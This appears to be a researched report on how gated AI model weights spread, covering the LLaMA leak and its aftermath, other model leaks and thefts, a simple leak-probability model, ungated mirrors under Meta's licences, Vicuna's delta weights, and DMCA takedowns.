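On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely, given the "seemingly minimal protections" around its release, and that the company appeared not to have carried out any meaningful risk assessment. In a press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), Hawley's office also described Meta's vetting as apparently minimal.

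The senators complained that Meta had done little to stop LLaMA from helping with crime. As an example, they wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA produced it. The comparison fairly describes the two products, since LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had not trained for conversation. But training LLaMA to refuse would have been a limited safeguard, since fine-tuning can undo that training.

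The senators' argument that Meta should have foreseen the leak is stronger. The New York Times later reported that Meta's legal and policy teams had resisted an open release and warned that people with bad intentions might get the technology. Meta had therefore discussed the danger internally, whether or not it had formally assessed it. The senators also acknowledged the case for openness, writing that outside researchers could find vulnerabilities and that concentrating AI in a few companies might stifle competition.

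They asked Meta to answer nine questions by 15 June. Besides asking about the number of approved researchers, they wanted to know:

- what safeguards Meta had used against a leak, and whether it had considered offering an API or a controlled environment on its own servers instead;
- how it had tracked the model's spread and misuse, including fraud and spam aimed at Meta's own users;
- whether it had changed its policies since the leak, and when it would consider a model too capable to release;
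- whether it had trained LLaMA on its customers' data.

VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach". Meta does not appear to have published a reply. The New York Times partly answered one of the senators' questions that December, when it published the figure of 4,000 researchers.

### Laptops, Alpaca and Vicuna

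LLaMA was hard to run at first. Even the smallest of its four models needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Analytics India Magazine. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running the models on ordinary computers. The next day the programmer Simon Willison described running the smallest model on a MacBook in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023). The title refers to Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose open release had led to many new tools. By 12 March someone had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer.

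Quantisation made this possible. The smallest model has about 6.7 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up about 13.4 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, they take up about 3.4 gigabytes, plus some overhead, and the file Willison used was about 4 gigabytes. A guide by cedrickchee (2023), *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer*, dates instructions for graphics cards with only 6 gigabytes of memory to 9 March. By 5 April, according to Justine (2023), a volunteer on llama.cpp, the project had 19,000 GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks. The volunteers had also made LLaMA load 100 times faster using half as much memory.

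Other groups trained LLaMA further. Researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca, a version that follows instructions, but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. They soon took down their public demo. A group called LMSYS made Vicuna, and others hosted unofficial copies. In edmundronald's Hugging Face discussion *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, a user suggested that a torrent would protect against a takedown by Meta.

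Much of this work could have happened without the leak:

| Work | Source of the weights | Did it need the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Presser's mirror | The leaker's personal link | Yes |
| llama.cpp | Many volunteers had signed up with Meta | Probably not to build it, but the leak gave it more users |
| Alpaca | Not stated, though the team was in talks with Meta | Probably not |
| Vicuna | Not stated | Unclear |
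| BasedGPT, a chatbot on the messaging service Discord | A legitimate download, according to its maker | No, if the maker is right |

The leak probably mattered most because it let more people work with LLaMA. Willison's instructions, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, told readers they could apply to Meta for the weights or use the torrent. Anyone still waiting for approval could use the torrent to start immediately.

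### Predictions of misuse and benefit

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Nobody fully knew what such models could do, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that each additional widely distributed model increased the chance of someone finding a dangerous capability. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up in the worst position, because LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

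Other researchers were less worried. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, yet there seemed to be no documented cases. On the download page, Presser compared LLaMA with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that had caused alarm before its release but, in Presser's view, no widespread harm. Di Ferrante thought open models would help prevent a monopoly, and other supporters of openness expected outside testing to improve safeguards.

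Some people misused LLaMA. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that users got BasedGPT to produce hate speech, but this is poor evidence against the leak because BasedGPT's maker claimed to have downloaded the model legitimately. The senators cited people using LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. According to Goldman, Reuters reported in November 2024 that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. That would seriously breach Meta's terms, but Goldman does not specify which version the army used or how it got the weights.

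None of these accounts links a large spam or fraud campaign to LLaMA. That counts somewhat against Ladish's prediction, but a phishing email rarely shows which model wrote it, and criminals could use other models. The senators noted that people had used ChatGPT for phishing and malware.

The evidence for technical benefits is better. Within weeks, volunteers had LLaMA running on much cheaper hardware, and Schneier's *Open-Source LLMs* described rapid improvements in training speed and model size. The safety benefits are harder to attribute to the leak. According to The New York Times, Stanford researchers showed that LLaMA could easily generate racist material. Supporters of openness wanted this kind of outside testing, but Meta's approved access was also meant to allow it.

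Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, expected the leak to damage trust between companies and researchers and make future releases harder, but Meta's next major release was more open.

### Did the leak lead to Llama 2?

LeCun's account in Goldman's article is the best evidence that the leak influenced Meta's decision to release Llama 2 openly. He recalled that demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. Developers and researchers messaged Zuckerberg, LeCun and the company's chief technology officer directly, urging them to release such models openly. The leaders debated the question in weekly calls, and by midsummer Zuckerberg had decided to release Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use.

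But Meta was considering openness before the leak. LeCun had long argued for it, and according to The New York Times, the researchers who built LLaMA had wanted to release it openly from the start. Meta also had commercial reasons. It was behind its competitors, and supporters of an open release expected outside developers to improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone. Meta would have seen some of the demand without the leak, since the 100,000 requests came through its own process.

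LeCun also strongly supported the side that won, and he was describing the decision more than a year later. The leak probably strengthened that side's case by showing what developers would do with the weights and how poorly the gate had restricted access. It may have led Meta to decide sooner, but the evidence doesn't show that Meta would have kept Llama 2 restricted without the leak.

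## How quickly have restricted weights become public?

LLaMA's weights became public seven days after Meta's gated release. Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9, image generators whose weights went first to researchers, both leaked within three weeks. Llama 3.1 405B leaked a day before Meta planned to release it. But OPT-175B, which had much the same application process as LLaMA, seems never to have leaked.

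The table gives each model's lag to public availability, the time from its first restricted release to the first public copy. Only a leak by someone with approved access tests a gate, because it cannot stop a developer from publishing files by mistake or a thief from copying them off the developer's own systems.

| Model | Restriction | First restricted access | First public copy | Lag | Likely route | Planned public release |
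|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Reviewed application | May 2022 | None known | None known | None known | None |
| Stable Diffusion | Academic research, on request | August 2022 | Before 22 August 2022 | Within three weeks | Unknown, perhaps an approved researcher | "Soon"; released 22 August 2022 |
| NovelAI | No downloads offered | None | October 2022 | Does not apply | Theft | None |
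| LLaMA | Reviewed application | 24 February 2023 | 3 March 2023 | Seven days | Approved applicant | None |
| SDXL 0.9 | Application with an academic email address | 22 June 2023 | By 9 July 2023 | At most 17 days | Approved researcher or early tester | Mid-July 2023, as version 1.0 |
| Miqu | Early access for customers | Unknown | January 2024 | Unknown | Customer's employee | None known |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Not yet released | None known | 22 July 2024 | One day before release | Probably a publishing mistake | 23 July 2024 |

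### Leaks by people with access

In August 2022, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said that only researchers could get the weights of the text-to-image model at first, and that a public release would follow soon. According to 80 Level, the developers required people to request the weights for academic use as a precaution against misuse and harm.

The weights reportedly reached 4chan before the public release. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, people there used the model to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. The entry dates the incident to 17 August, which may not be the date of the leak, and relies on a single TechCrunch article. ActuIA also reported a leak before the release. Neither account identifies the leaker. An approved researcher is an obvious possibility, but several organisations had worked on the model and presumably had copies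 too. Stability AI also had more than 10,000 beta testers making images, but they may never have had the weights.

The leak shortened the public's wait by only a few days. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (Willison, 2022) linked to the general release on 22 August, five days after the date given in the database. The official version included a filter for offensive images, but ActuIA noted that users could turn it off, so anyone who wanted to make deepfakes could have done so a few days later without the leak.

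In June 2023 Stability AI asked researchers who wanted SDXL 0.9, a larger successor, to apply through Hugging Face using an academic email address. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, and the company planned an open release of version 1.0 in mid-July. Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models, kept a dated guide to the release. It reported that the model had "leaked to torrent sites" and warned that malicious files were circulating under the SDXL name. Civitai had uploaded the model but was waiting for Stability AI's permission to allow downloads.

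On 9 July, Civitai noticed that Stability AI had quietly opened the 0.9 weights to everyone. Two days later the application form was back, but Stability AI was accepting every applicant. It released version 1.0 on 26 July.

The academic application may not have failed in this case. Civitai wrote that testers and community creators also had early access, so the leaker may never have filled in the form.

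Miqu, a quantised copy of a language model from the French company Mistral AI, appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. This model had no public application form either, and the customer had presumably received it through a business agreement. The case is therefore a test of how far a developer can trust selected partners.

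LLaMA is therefore the only case in the table with good evidence that someone got the weights through an application process and then posted them. That evidence is only the personal download link in the leaked files. Futurism also inferred, in *Loose Lips*, that someone with early access was the most likely source.

### Publishing mistakes before launch

Copies of Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest Llama model, were already circulating on 4chan the day before Meta released the model on 23 July 2024. GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* traced them to a Hugging Face repository that had "accidentally" exposed the files (the quotation marks are the newsletter's). NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* reported that the repository soon disappeared and that its owner had apparently failed to make it private in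 time.

The size of the leaked files suggests that they contained the complete model. At two bytes each, 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, and GenAI360 reported that the leak was almost 820 gigabytes. NewBeeNLP's figure of about 764 gigabytes is the same amount if it used binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger.

How the weights leaked is less certain. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) traced the leak to Microsoft, but it may have been referring to the model's test results, which leaked at about the same time. If a partner company received the weights early and then exposed them, the case would resemble Miqu more than a mistake by Meta. In either case, Meta had not yet opened its public request form for this model, so nobody had bypassed it.

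A similar slip nearly happened at OpenAI in 2025. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* described repositories named after two unreleased models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on accounts whose members included OpenAI staff. Someone soon deleted the repositories. OpenAI published the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* on 5 August. In its launch post, OpenAI joked about the leak by showing gpt-oss-120b trying to find leaked details of its own design online. These sources mention names and technical details, but not a working copy of the weights. A full leak would have done OpenAI little harm, because it was about to release both models under the Apache 2.0 licence.

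Companies also publish other files by mistake. In 2026 Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code did not include the Claude models' weights.

### Theft and unauthorised access

NovelAI is an online service for generating stories and images. Its developer, Anlatan, did not offer its models for download, but stolen copies appeared online in October 2022.

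In a takedown notice sent to GitHub on 30 November, Anlatan (2022) wrote that a user without authorised access to its private code had copied part of it into a public project, which also linked to the leaked software. It was the second time Anlatan had found this user distributing its model and code. The notice listed 23 forks, which are copies of a project made by other GitHub users. Most of the projects had "lowvram" in their names, short for low video memory, so people were apparently adapting the stolen software for cheaper graphics cards within two months of the theft.

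Weights kept on a company's own servers can still leak, as NovelAI's did. But they can be taken from fewer places than weights offered as a gated download, because each recipient holds another copy.

Two more recent incidents are easy to confuse with leaks of weights. In November 2025, Suno, which makes an AI music generator, discovered that a hacker had accessed its systems. The company described the accessed material as mainly outdated source code, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities, and said it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems. The reported access let the group use the model but did not give it a copy of the weights.

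### Restricted models with no known leak

OPT-175B is the most useful comparison with LLaMA because Meta gated both models in much the same way. Meta had granted 668 entities access to OPT-175B by late July 2022, yet no copy seems to have become public. When LLaMA leaked in March 2023, Vice called it the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. If Vice was right, OPT-175B had gone about ten months without leaking. This evidence is indirect, since Vice was writing about LLaMA and may not have looked for copies of OPT-175B.

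GLM-130B may be another example, since it also had a request form and no leak of it seems to have attracted much attention. AlphaFold 3 had even tighter restrictions, though the questions are somewhat different for scientific models.

It is hard to be sure that a model has never leaked. A torrent with two users could disappear without anyone reporting it, and researchers could share the weights privately for years. Private sharing wouldn't count as a leak here, because the weights would not be public, but people the developer had not approved would still have them.

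### Why famous leaks overstate the leak rate

Estimating how often restricted weights leak requires a count of all restricted models, including obscure ones, and no such count seems to exist. A list of famous leaks omits the models that didn't leak. If developers restricted 50 models and five leaked, the leak rate would be 10%, but the news would cover only those five, so someone relying on it would see a rate of 100%.

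Even the list of leaks is incomplete. Futurism described LLaMA as probably the first proprietary AI to spread before its official release, although NovelAI's stolen model had already been circulating for five months. NovelAI's leak may have been easier to overlook because the company was much smaller than Meta. The true number of leaks could therefore be higher than the known number, though leaks of models that few people want probably do less harm.

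The lags in the table also look shorter than they would in a complete record. Stable Diffusion's weights became public after three weeks, so its lag could not have been longer than that. Stability AI opened SDXL 0.9 to everyone after 17 days, which limited its lag in the same way. Had either model stayed gated for a year, it might have leaked months later or not at all.

Leaving OPT-175B out of an average would make this worse, because its lag, though unknown, was probably longer than ten months. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They count each of those patients as having survived at least until the trial ended, rather than dropping them from the survival figures. With so few restricted models on record, even this method would give only a rough estimate.

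### Popularity, file size and substitutes

Several differences between LLaMA and OPT-175B could explain why only LLaMA leaked. One is that far more people wanted LLaMA, judging by the number of requests Meta received for each model. A developer is likely to approve more people for a popular model, and anyone who leaks it has a bigger audience.

LLaMA was also easier to use than OPT-175B, which takes up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and needed data-centre hardware. LLaMA's smallest model was soon running on laptops. Image generators were smaller still. Stable Diffusion's two main parts together have 983 million weights, or about 4 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the model ran on a graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory. SDXL 0.9 needed a card with only 8 gigabytes.

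At 100 megabits per second, Stable Diffusion would take about five minutes to download and Llama 3.1 405B about 18 hours, but the larger model still leaked. One careless or determined person with a fast connection can post a large file, but few of the people who download it will have the hardware to run it. NewBeeNLP noted that Llama 3.1 405B needed several high-end data-centre GPUs, so most people could do little more than store it during its one day of early availability.

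People also have less reason to leak a model if they can already get something similar. Anyone could download the smaller OPT models, and from July 2022 those who wanted a very large model could use BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. *Runaway LLaMA* cites BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B, another open model, as projects that had so far done far more good than harm. LLaMA was more attractive than either to people with ordinary computers. By 2025, companies such as OpenAI were offering capable models without a gate, which may have reduced demand for leaks further.

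SDXL 0.9 leaked even though earlier versions of Stable Diffusion were freely available and an open release was weeks away. Its audience was large and impatient, and the files were easy to use. We can't tell from so few cases which of these factors mattered, because OPT-175B had fewer applicants, larger files and closer substitutes all at once.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

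The calculation for LLaMA's 4,000 recipients extends to any number of recipients and level of risk. It is only an illustration, because the real risk per person is unknown.

Let *n* be the number of recipients and *p* the probability that any one of them leaks the weights. Each recipient keeps them private with probability 1 − *p*. If the recipients behave independently, all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is:

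1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p* is again 0.001. The chance of a leak is about 10% with 100 recipients, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. To keep the chance below 10% with 1,000 recipients, a developer would need people so reliable that fewer than one in 9,500 would leak the weights. A form and an email address are probably not enough to select such people. Cutting the number of recipients is a surer method, but it defeats much of the purpose of sharing a model with researchers.

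David Lindner of the security company Contrast Security told Fortune that a leak of Mythos was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. *Model weight leak*, an entry in PromptRiskDB's catalogue of AI risks, adds that a larger group of recipients makes the source of a leak harder to identify.

With *p* at 0.001, the model gives about a 51% chance that none of OPT-175B's 668 recipients would leak it. Its clean record therefore doesn't show that Meta's manual review picked unusually trustworthy people. The chance of no leak falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about one in 220. LLaMA had one known leak among 4,000 recipients, or perhaps fewer by that date, which is compatible with the same *p* as OPT-175B. The 668 recipients were entities, so more than 668 people may have been able to leak OPT-175B.

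How quickly LLaMA leaked is harder to reconcile with these numbers. If each of 4,000 recipients had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights over a year, and the risk was the same every day, the chance of a leak in the first week would be only about 7%. Either *p* was higher for LLaMA or the risk was greatest at the start, when interest peaked and many people were still waiting for access. The second explanation also fits the two image generators, though people may be more likely to remember fast leaks.

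The model's weakest assumption is that recipients leak independently. Recipients in the same laboratory may keep the weights on one server, so a single intrusion would expose all their copies. Suppose 1,000 recipients work in 100 laboratories, and the members of each laboratory either all leak the files or all keep them private. With *p* still at 0.001 for each person, the chance of a leak falls from 63% to about 10%, because there are only 100 separate chances. For real laboratories, the figure would be between these two.

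A model's popularity also affects the chance of a leak by all its recipients at once. If half of all models attract no interest, so nobody leaks them, and *p* is 0.002 for the rest, the average is still 0.001. With 1,000 recipients, the chance of a leak is then about 43% for a model picked at random, but 86% for a popular model and zero for an unpopular one. The average therefore understates the risk for the developer of a popular model.

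An approved researcher can give the weights to five colleagues without the developer knowing, so the number of people able to leak them may be several times the number of approvals. Stability AI's early testers also added to the number of people who could leak SDXL 0.9, since they had the weights but weren't necessarily among the academics who applied.

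## How do ungated copies get around a gate?

Many ungated copies appear without a leak. Since Llama 2, Meta's licences have let people who hold the weights pass them on, and have not required the new host to set up a gate. On the day Meta released Llama 3, the AI research group NousResearch opened an ungated page for it.

### What Meta's licences let people pass on

The original LLaMA licence allowed copying only for non-commercial research, so a public mirror was hard to defend. Meta dropped that limit for Llama 2, and later versions mostly changed the labels that a copy has to carry:

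| Version | What must accompany a copy | Required branding | Use to improve other language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | The agreement and a "Notice" text file | None | Prohibited |
| Llama 3 | The same | "Built with Meta Llama 3"; names of models made with it start with "Llama 3" | Prohibited |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | The same | "Built with Llama"; names of models made with it start with "Llama" | Allowed |

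*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of two of these agreements, shows that Meta tightened the wording on when the branding applies. Under Llama 3, a product that "uses" the model had to display the label, while from 3.1 the rule covers products that contain it. The redistribution clause then stayed the same in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025).

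No version of the Llama license requires a distributor to collect names, check recipients or ask Meta first. The gated page for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* displays the whole agreement and the acceptable-use policy, and neither requires users to keep copies behind a gate. The use policy comes closest to requiring screening, since users agree not to "use, or allow others to use" the model for purposes such as fraud or weapons development. Meta could perhaps argue that someone who hosts the weights without any checks is allowing misuse.

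Under the later Llama licences, as under Llama 2's, anyone who uses or distributes the weights accepts the licence. Another clause covers people who receive the model from a licensee as part of a finished product, so Meta evidently expected some users to get it indirectly. Someone who accepts the licence by using a mirrored copy has the same right to host another mirror as someone who filled in Meta's form, so in principle one approved user could lawfully supply everyone else.

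A mirror gives people the files but no extra rights. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model still needs a separate licence, wherever it got the weights. The EU exclusion in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers distribution as well as use, so a company based in Berlin may not host a mirror of a multimodal Llama 4 model. An American company may host one, and the licence doesn't require it to block European visitors.

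### From a gated page to a single command

Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released on 18 April 2024, is a good example of how widely copies of a gated model can spread. Visitors to Meta's own Hugging Face page for the model have to share their contact information before they can download it.

NousResearch's *Meta-Llama-3-8B* page was also created on 18 April, and its file list dates the weights to about the same time. The four weight files total 16.07 gigabytes, the size of 8.03 billion weights at two bytes each, so this is the complete model and not a reduced version. The same folder contains Meta's licence and use policy but no file called "Notice", so NousResearch may have missed a formality.

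Quantised copies came next. NousResearch's *Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-GGUF* offers the chat version of the model in files of 4.92 and 5.73 gigabytes, or about 4.9 and 5.7 bits per weight. This copy also includes the licence and use policy.

The easiest route was through Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on users' own computers. Ollama's *Llama 3* (2024), published on release day, told users to install the program and type `ollama run llama3`. The command fetches a 4-bit copy of the chat version from Ollama's online registry of models. The entry, Ollama's *llama3:8b*, lists a 4.7-gigabyte file with Meta's licence attached. The instructions do not mention an account, a form or an "I Accept" button, so many users have probably accepted the licence by using the model, without reading the terms.

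Meta encourages people to take this route. Its developer tutorial, *Running Llama on Mac*, tells readers to install Ollama and enter `ollama pull llama3`, with no step for requesting access. The tutorial also says that the copy is quantised, so Meta knew it was sending readers to someone else's repackaged version. After this, it would be awkward for Meta to argue that hosting Llama without a gate itself breaches the use policy.

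Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* combines the model's weights and the software that runs them in a single file. Users can download it from Hugging Face by running a command in the instructions. The command includes no access token, so it would fail if the page were gated.

### How soon mirrors appear and how many people use them

NousResearch was about as quick with other Llama releases. The hosting company Featherless dates the group's copy of Llama 2 to 18 July 2023, the day of the release (*Llama 2 7b hf*, 2023), and the copy of Llama 3.1 to 24 July 2024, one day after the release (*Meta Llama 3.1 8B*, 2024). Other people may have posted copies sooner, so the public waited at most this long. LLaMA took seven days to become public through a leak, while ungated copies of its successors were available within about a day without a leak.

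Even so, most people who download Llama 3 8B from Hugging Face seem to use the gated page. In August 2026, Meta's page showed 1,504,603 downloads over the previous month, and the mirror, NousResearch's *Meta Llama 3 8B*, showed 251,431, about a sixth as many. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, hosts an ungated copy of the chat version, *llama-3-8b-Instruct*. It had 24,638 downloads in a month at around the same time, but because it's the chat version, its count isn't directly comparable with the other two.

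These counts are a poor guide to how many people downloaded the model. Longpre and colleagues removed repeat downloads from their own data and still found that automated software inflated the figures for older models. Their example is vLLM, a program for running models that automatically downloads one of the small OPT models whenever its developers test new code. An ungated copy is convenient for such tests because the script doesn't need a token. Some of the mirror's 251,431 downloads may therefore come from machines whose owners could easily have passed Meta's gate.

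The comparison also leaves out downloads from other sites. By mid-2026, Ollama's registry had recorded 24.2 million downloads of Llama 3, apparently counting both the 8B and 70B models. That is an average of about 930,000 a month over the 26 months since release. Ollama may count downloads differently from Hugging Face, and people may have downloaded the model far more often when it was new. Still, the figure is large enough that ungated copies of Llama 3 may have reached about as many computers as the gated originals.

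### Groups that repackage models

Longpre and colleagues' data cover downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 of models created during that year. Three groups make up the repackagers' share of over 22%. The largest, lmstudio-community, prepares models for LM Studio, a desktop program similar to Ollama. It had 16.4% of the downloads, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The other two are comfy, which serves users of the image and video program ComfyUI, and mlx-community, which converts models for Apple computers.

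This figure measures repackaging in general, not the share of users who avoid gates. The groups also repackage models that anyone can download from the original developer, and people have good reasons to want those versions, such as a format that opens in the program they already use. Longpre and colleagues do not report how many of the downloads were of models that the original developer had gated.

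In their list of the most downloaded models, a quantised copy of Meta's gated Llama 3.2 1B accounted for 1.0% of the year's downloads. A copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B in the same format accounted for 0.9%, even though its developer, Alibaba, does not gate that model. If people had wanted the Llama copy mainly to avoid Meta's form, it should have been much more popular than the Qwen one. This is only a small piece of evidence, but it suggests that the format was probably the main attraction for both.

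The gate clearly matters to some users, such as the person in *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending* who switched to Unsloth's copies after a long wait. Download counts can't distinguish these users from people who just wanted a smaller file.

### Mirrors that break the terms

A mirror that the licence allows can still fail to meet its terms. Unsloth's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B* repository includes the full 16.1 gigabytes of weights but no licence or "Notice" file. The page's description can't contain the agreement either, because that file is only 3.12 kilobytes and the Llama 3 licence is 7.8. Unsloth could fix this by adding two text files.

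Mirrors of the original LLaMA have a more serious problem, because its licence did not allow general redistribution. One copy on Hugging Face, *llama 7b*, has a notice instead of a gate, requesting that people use the files only if Meta had already approved their access and they had lost their copy or had trouble converting it. Nothing on the page checks this, so anyone else could download the files by ignoring the notice.

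Visitors may find it hard to tell whether a mirror is lawful. A lawful copy of Llama 3 and an unauthorised copy of LLaMA can both have a tidy page with a licence attached, but the licence terms differ. Whether a developer can get an unauthorised copy taken down is a separate matter of copyright and contract law.

### Delta weights

Some researchers who fine-tuned LLaMA looked for a way to share their work without sharing Meta's model. LMSYS, the group behind the chatbot Vicuna, published only the difference between its model's weights and LLaMA's. It wrote that it released these "delta weights" to comply with the LLaMA licence.

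Fine-tuning changes the values of a model's weights but usually leaves their number and arrangement alone, so each weight in Vicuna has a counterpart in LLaMA. LMSYS subtracted one from the other:

delta = Vicuna − LLaMA

Users who already had LLaMA could reverse the subtraction:

LLaMA + delta = Vicuna

With made-up numbers for three of the billions of weights, the addition looks like this:

| Weight | LLaMA | Delta | Vicuna |
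|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.42 | +0.03 | 0.45 |
| Second | −0.17 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The script *apply delta* does the addition in one line of code, `param.data += delta.state_dict()[name]`, which it repeats for each named block of weights. The delta has a value for every weight, so it is as large as the model. LMSYS warned that the conversion needed around 30 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops had, though it also described a method that used less.

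The delta can't run a chatbot on its own. Someone who sees only a delta of +0.03 can't tell whether the original weight was 0.42 or −0.90. LMSYS warned in its *Vicuna Model Card* that the delta "cannot be used directly". The method therefore relied on Meta's gate, since applying for LLaMA was the only authorised way to get the original weights.

But LLaMA had leaked nearly four weeks before LMSYS announced Vicuna on 30 March 2023, so anyone could combine the delta with a leaked copy. StableVicuna was also released as a delta. In discussing that model, the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, describes the LLaMA weights as "not openly available" but notes that a leaked version was in wide circulation.

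After the leak, delta weights could no longer limit who used Vicuna, but they still let LMSYS release the model without distributing Meta's weights itself. That mattered to a research group that wanted to comply with the licence. LMSYS may have been more careful than it needed to be, since the licence did allow copies for non-commercial research.

Other people soon added Vicuna's delta to the LLaMA weights and published the result. The Hugging Face user myaniu posted a complete model, *Vicuna-7B*, with a page that describes it as this sum. The page labels the model Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, although both LLaMA and LMSYS's Vicuna had non-commercial licences. The uploader could not change those terms, so a company that trusted the label could have broken them without knowing.

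A merged copy of Vicuna also exposes its base model, LLaMA, because anyone who has the copy can subtract the public delta and recover LLaMA, apart from small rounding errors. Even if LLaMA had never leaked, one person posting a merged Vicuna would have been enough to make LLaMA public.

LMSYS later stopped doing this. A newer copy of its instructions, *vicuna weights version*, describes the addition as necessary only for the first version of the weights. Vicuna 1.5 is based on Llama 2 and, according to LMSYS's *vicuna 7b v1.5*, carries the Llama 2 licence, so LMSYS no longer had to leave out Meta's part.

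## Can copyright and contract claims stop redistribution?

Developers can often get restricted weights removed from a large hosting site by claiming copyright, although no US court seems to have decided whether a developer owns copyright in its weights. If the uploader contests the claim, the developer has to sue to keep the files off the site. Contract claims are strongest against someone who clicked to accept a licence and much weaker against people who copied the weights from that person.

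### How a US takedown works

The US procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* explains how the site applies it:

1. The copyright owner checks that the copy is unauthorised and sends GitHub a takedown notice identifying the work and the infringing material.
2. If the notice covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it promptly. If it covers only some files, GitHub first gives the uploader about one business day to remove them.
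3. An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, which GitHub passes to the copyright owner.
4. The copyright owner then has 10 to 14 days to file a lawsuit and send GitHub a copy of the complaint.
5. If no complaint arrives in that time, GitHub restores the material.

Hugging Face sometimes handles copyright complaints informally at first. In *Copyright infringement*, a user named Bwant complained about a model. A staff member asked the uploader to respond and invited Bwant to send a DMCA notice if the two couldn't settle the matter. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the site's formal process refers to "14 U.S. business days".

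Hosts have good reason to comply with takedown notices without working out who is right. A host that follows the DMCA's steps is not liable for infringing files that its users upload. If it ignores a valid notice, it may lose that protection, and GitHub points out that a single infringement claim can carry damages of up to $150,000. Removing a repository costs almost nothing by comparison. GitHub therefore checks that a notice contains the required statements and leaves the parties to argue about the rest. A host's removal of weights is thus very weak evidence that copyright protects them.

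Sending a takedown notice carries some risk. Senders make the notice under penalty of perjury, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can owe damages and legal fees, as Ai2's *DMCA Policy* (2025) warns. But a developer that sincerely believes it owns copyright in its weights isn't knowingly misrepresenting anything, and that belief is easy to defend while the law remains unsettled.

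### Stability AI and NovelAI

Hugging Face's public list includes notices from Stability AI on 20 October 2022, NovelAI on 22 November 2022 and Meta on 6 March 2023.

Stability AI complained about Runway's upload of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model Runway had helped to develop. According to julien-c, in *Legal issue(s)*, Stability AI called the upload a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face put a warning on the page while it waited for a formal request. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, that researchers from Runway and LMU Munich had created the model, and that Stability AI had donated computing power to retrain it. Stability AI then withdrew its request and the model stayed up. The two companies disagreed about who had the right to release the weights, so they never addressed whether weights can be copyrighted at all.

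Stability AI had more success with leaked SDXL files. In *Legal issue(s)*, a thread started by multimodalart, Hugging Face told an uploader that it would make the repository private under its content policy until the leaked model was gone. The uploader deleted the folder. A host can enforce its own policy whether or not a court would uphold the copyright claim.

NovelAI's developer, Anlatan, sent notices to several hosts. A Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes Anlatan's 12 November 2022 complaint to Google about an online notebook used to distribute the leaked model files. Later that month, Anlatan sent GitHub a notice that named server code. Because programmers wrote that code, the company had a firmer copyright claim to it than to the weights.

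These notices may not have removed every copy, even from the sites that received them. A 4.27-gigabyte file labelled "NovelAI Leak" was available on Hugging Face for about two years. The label could be wrong, and Anlatan may never have reported the file.

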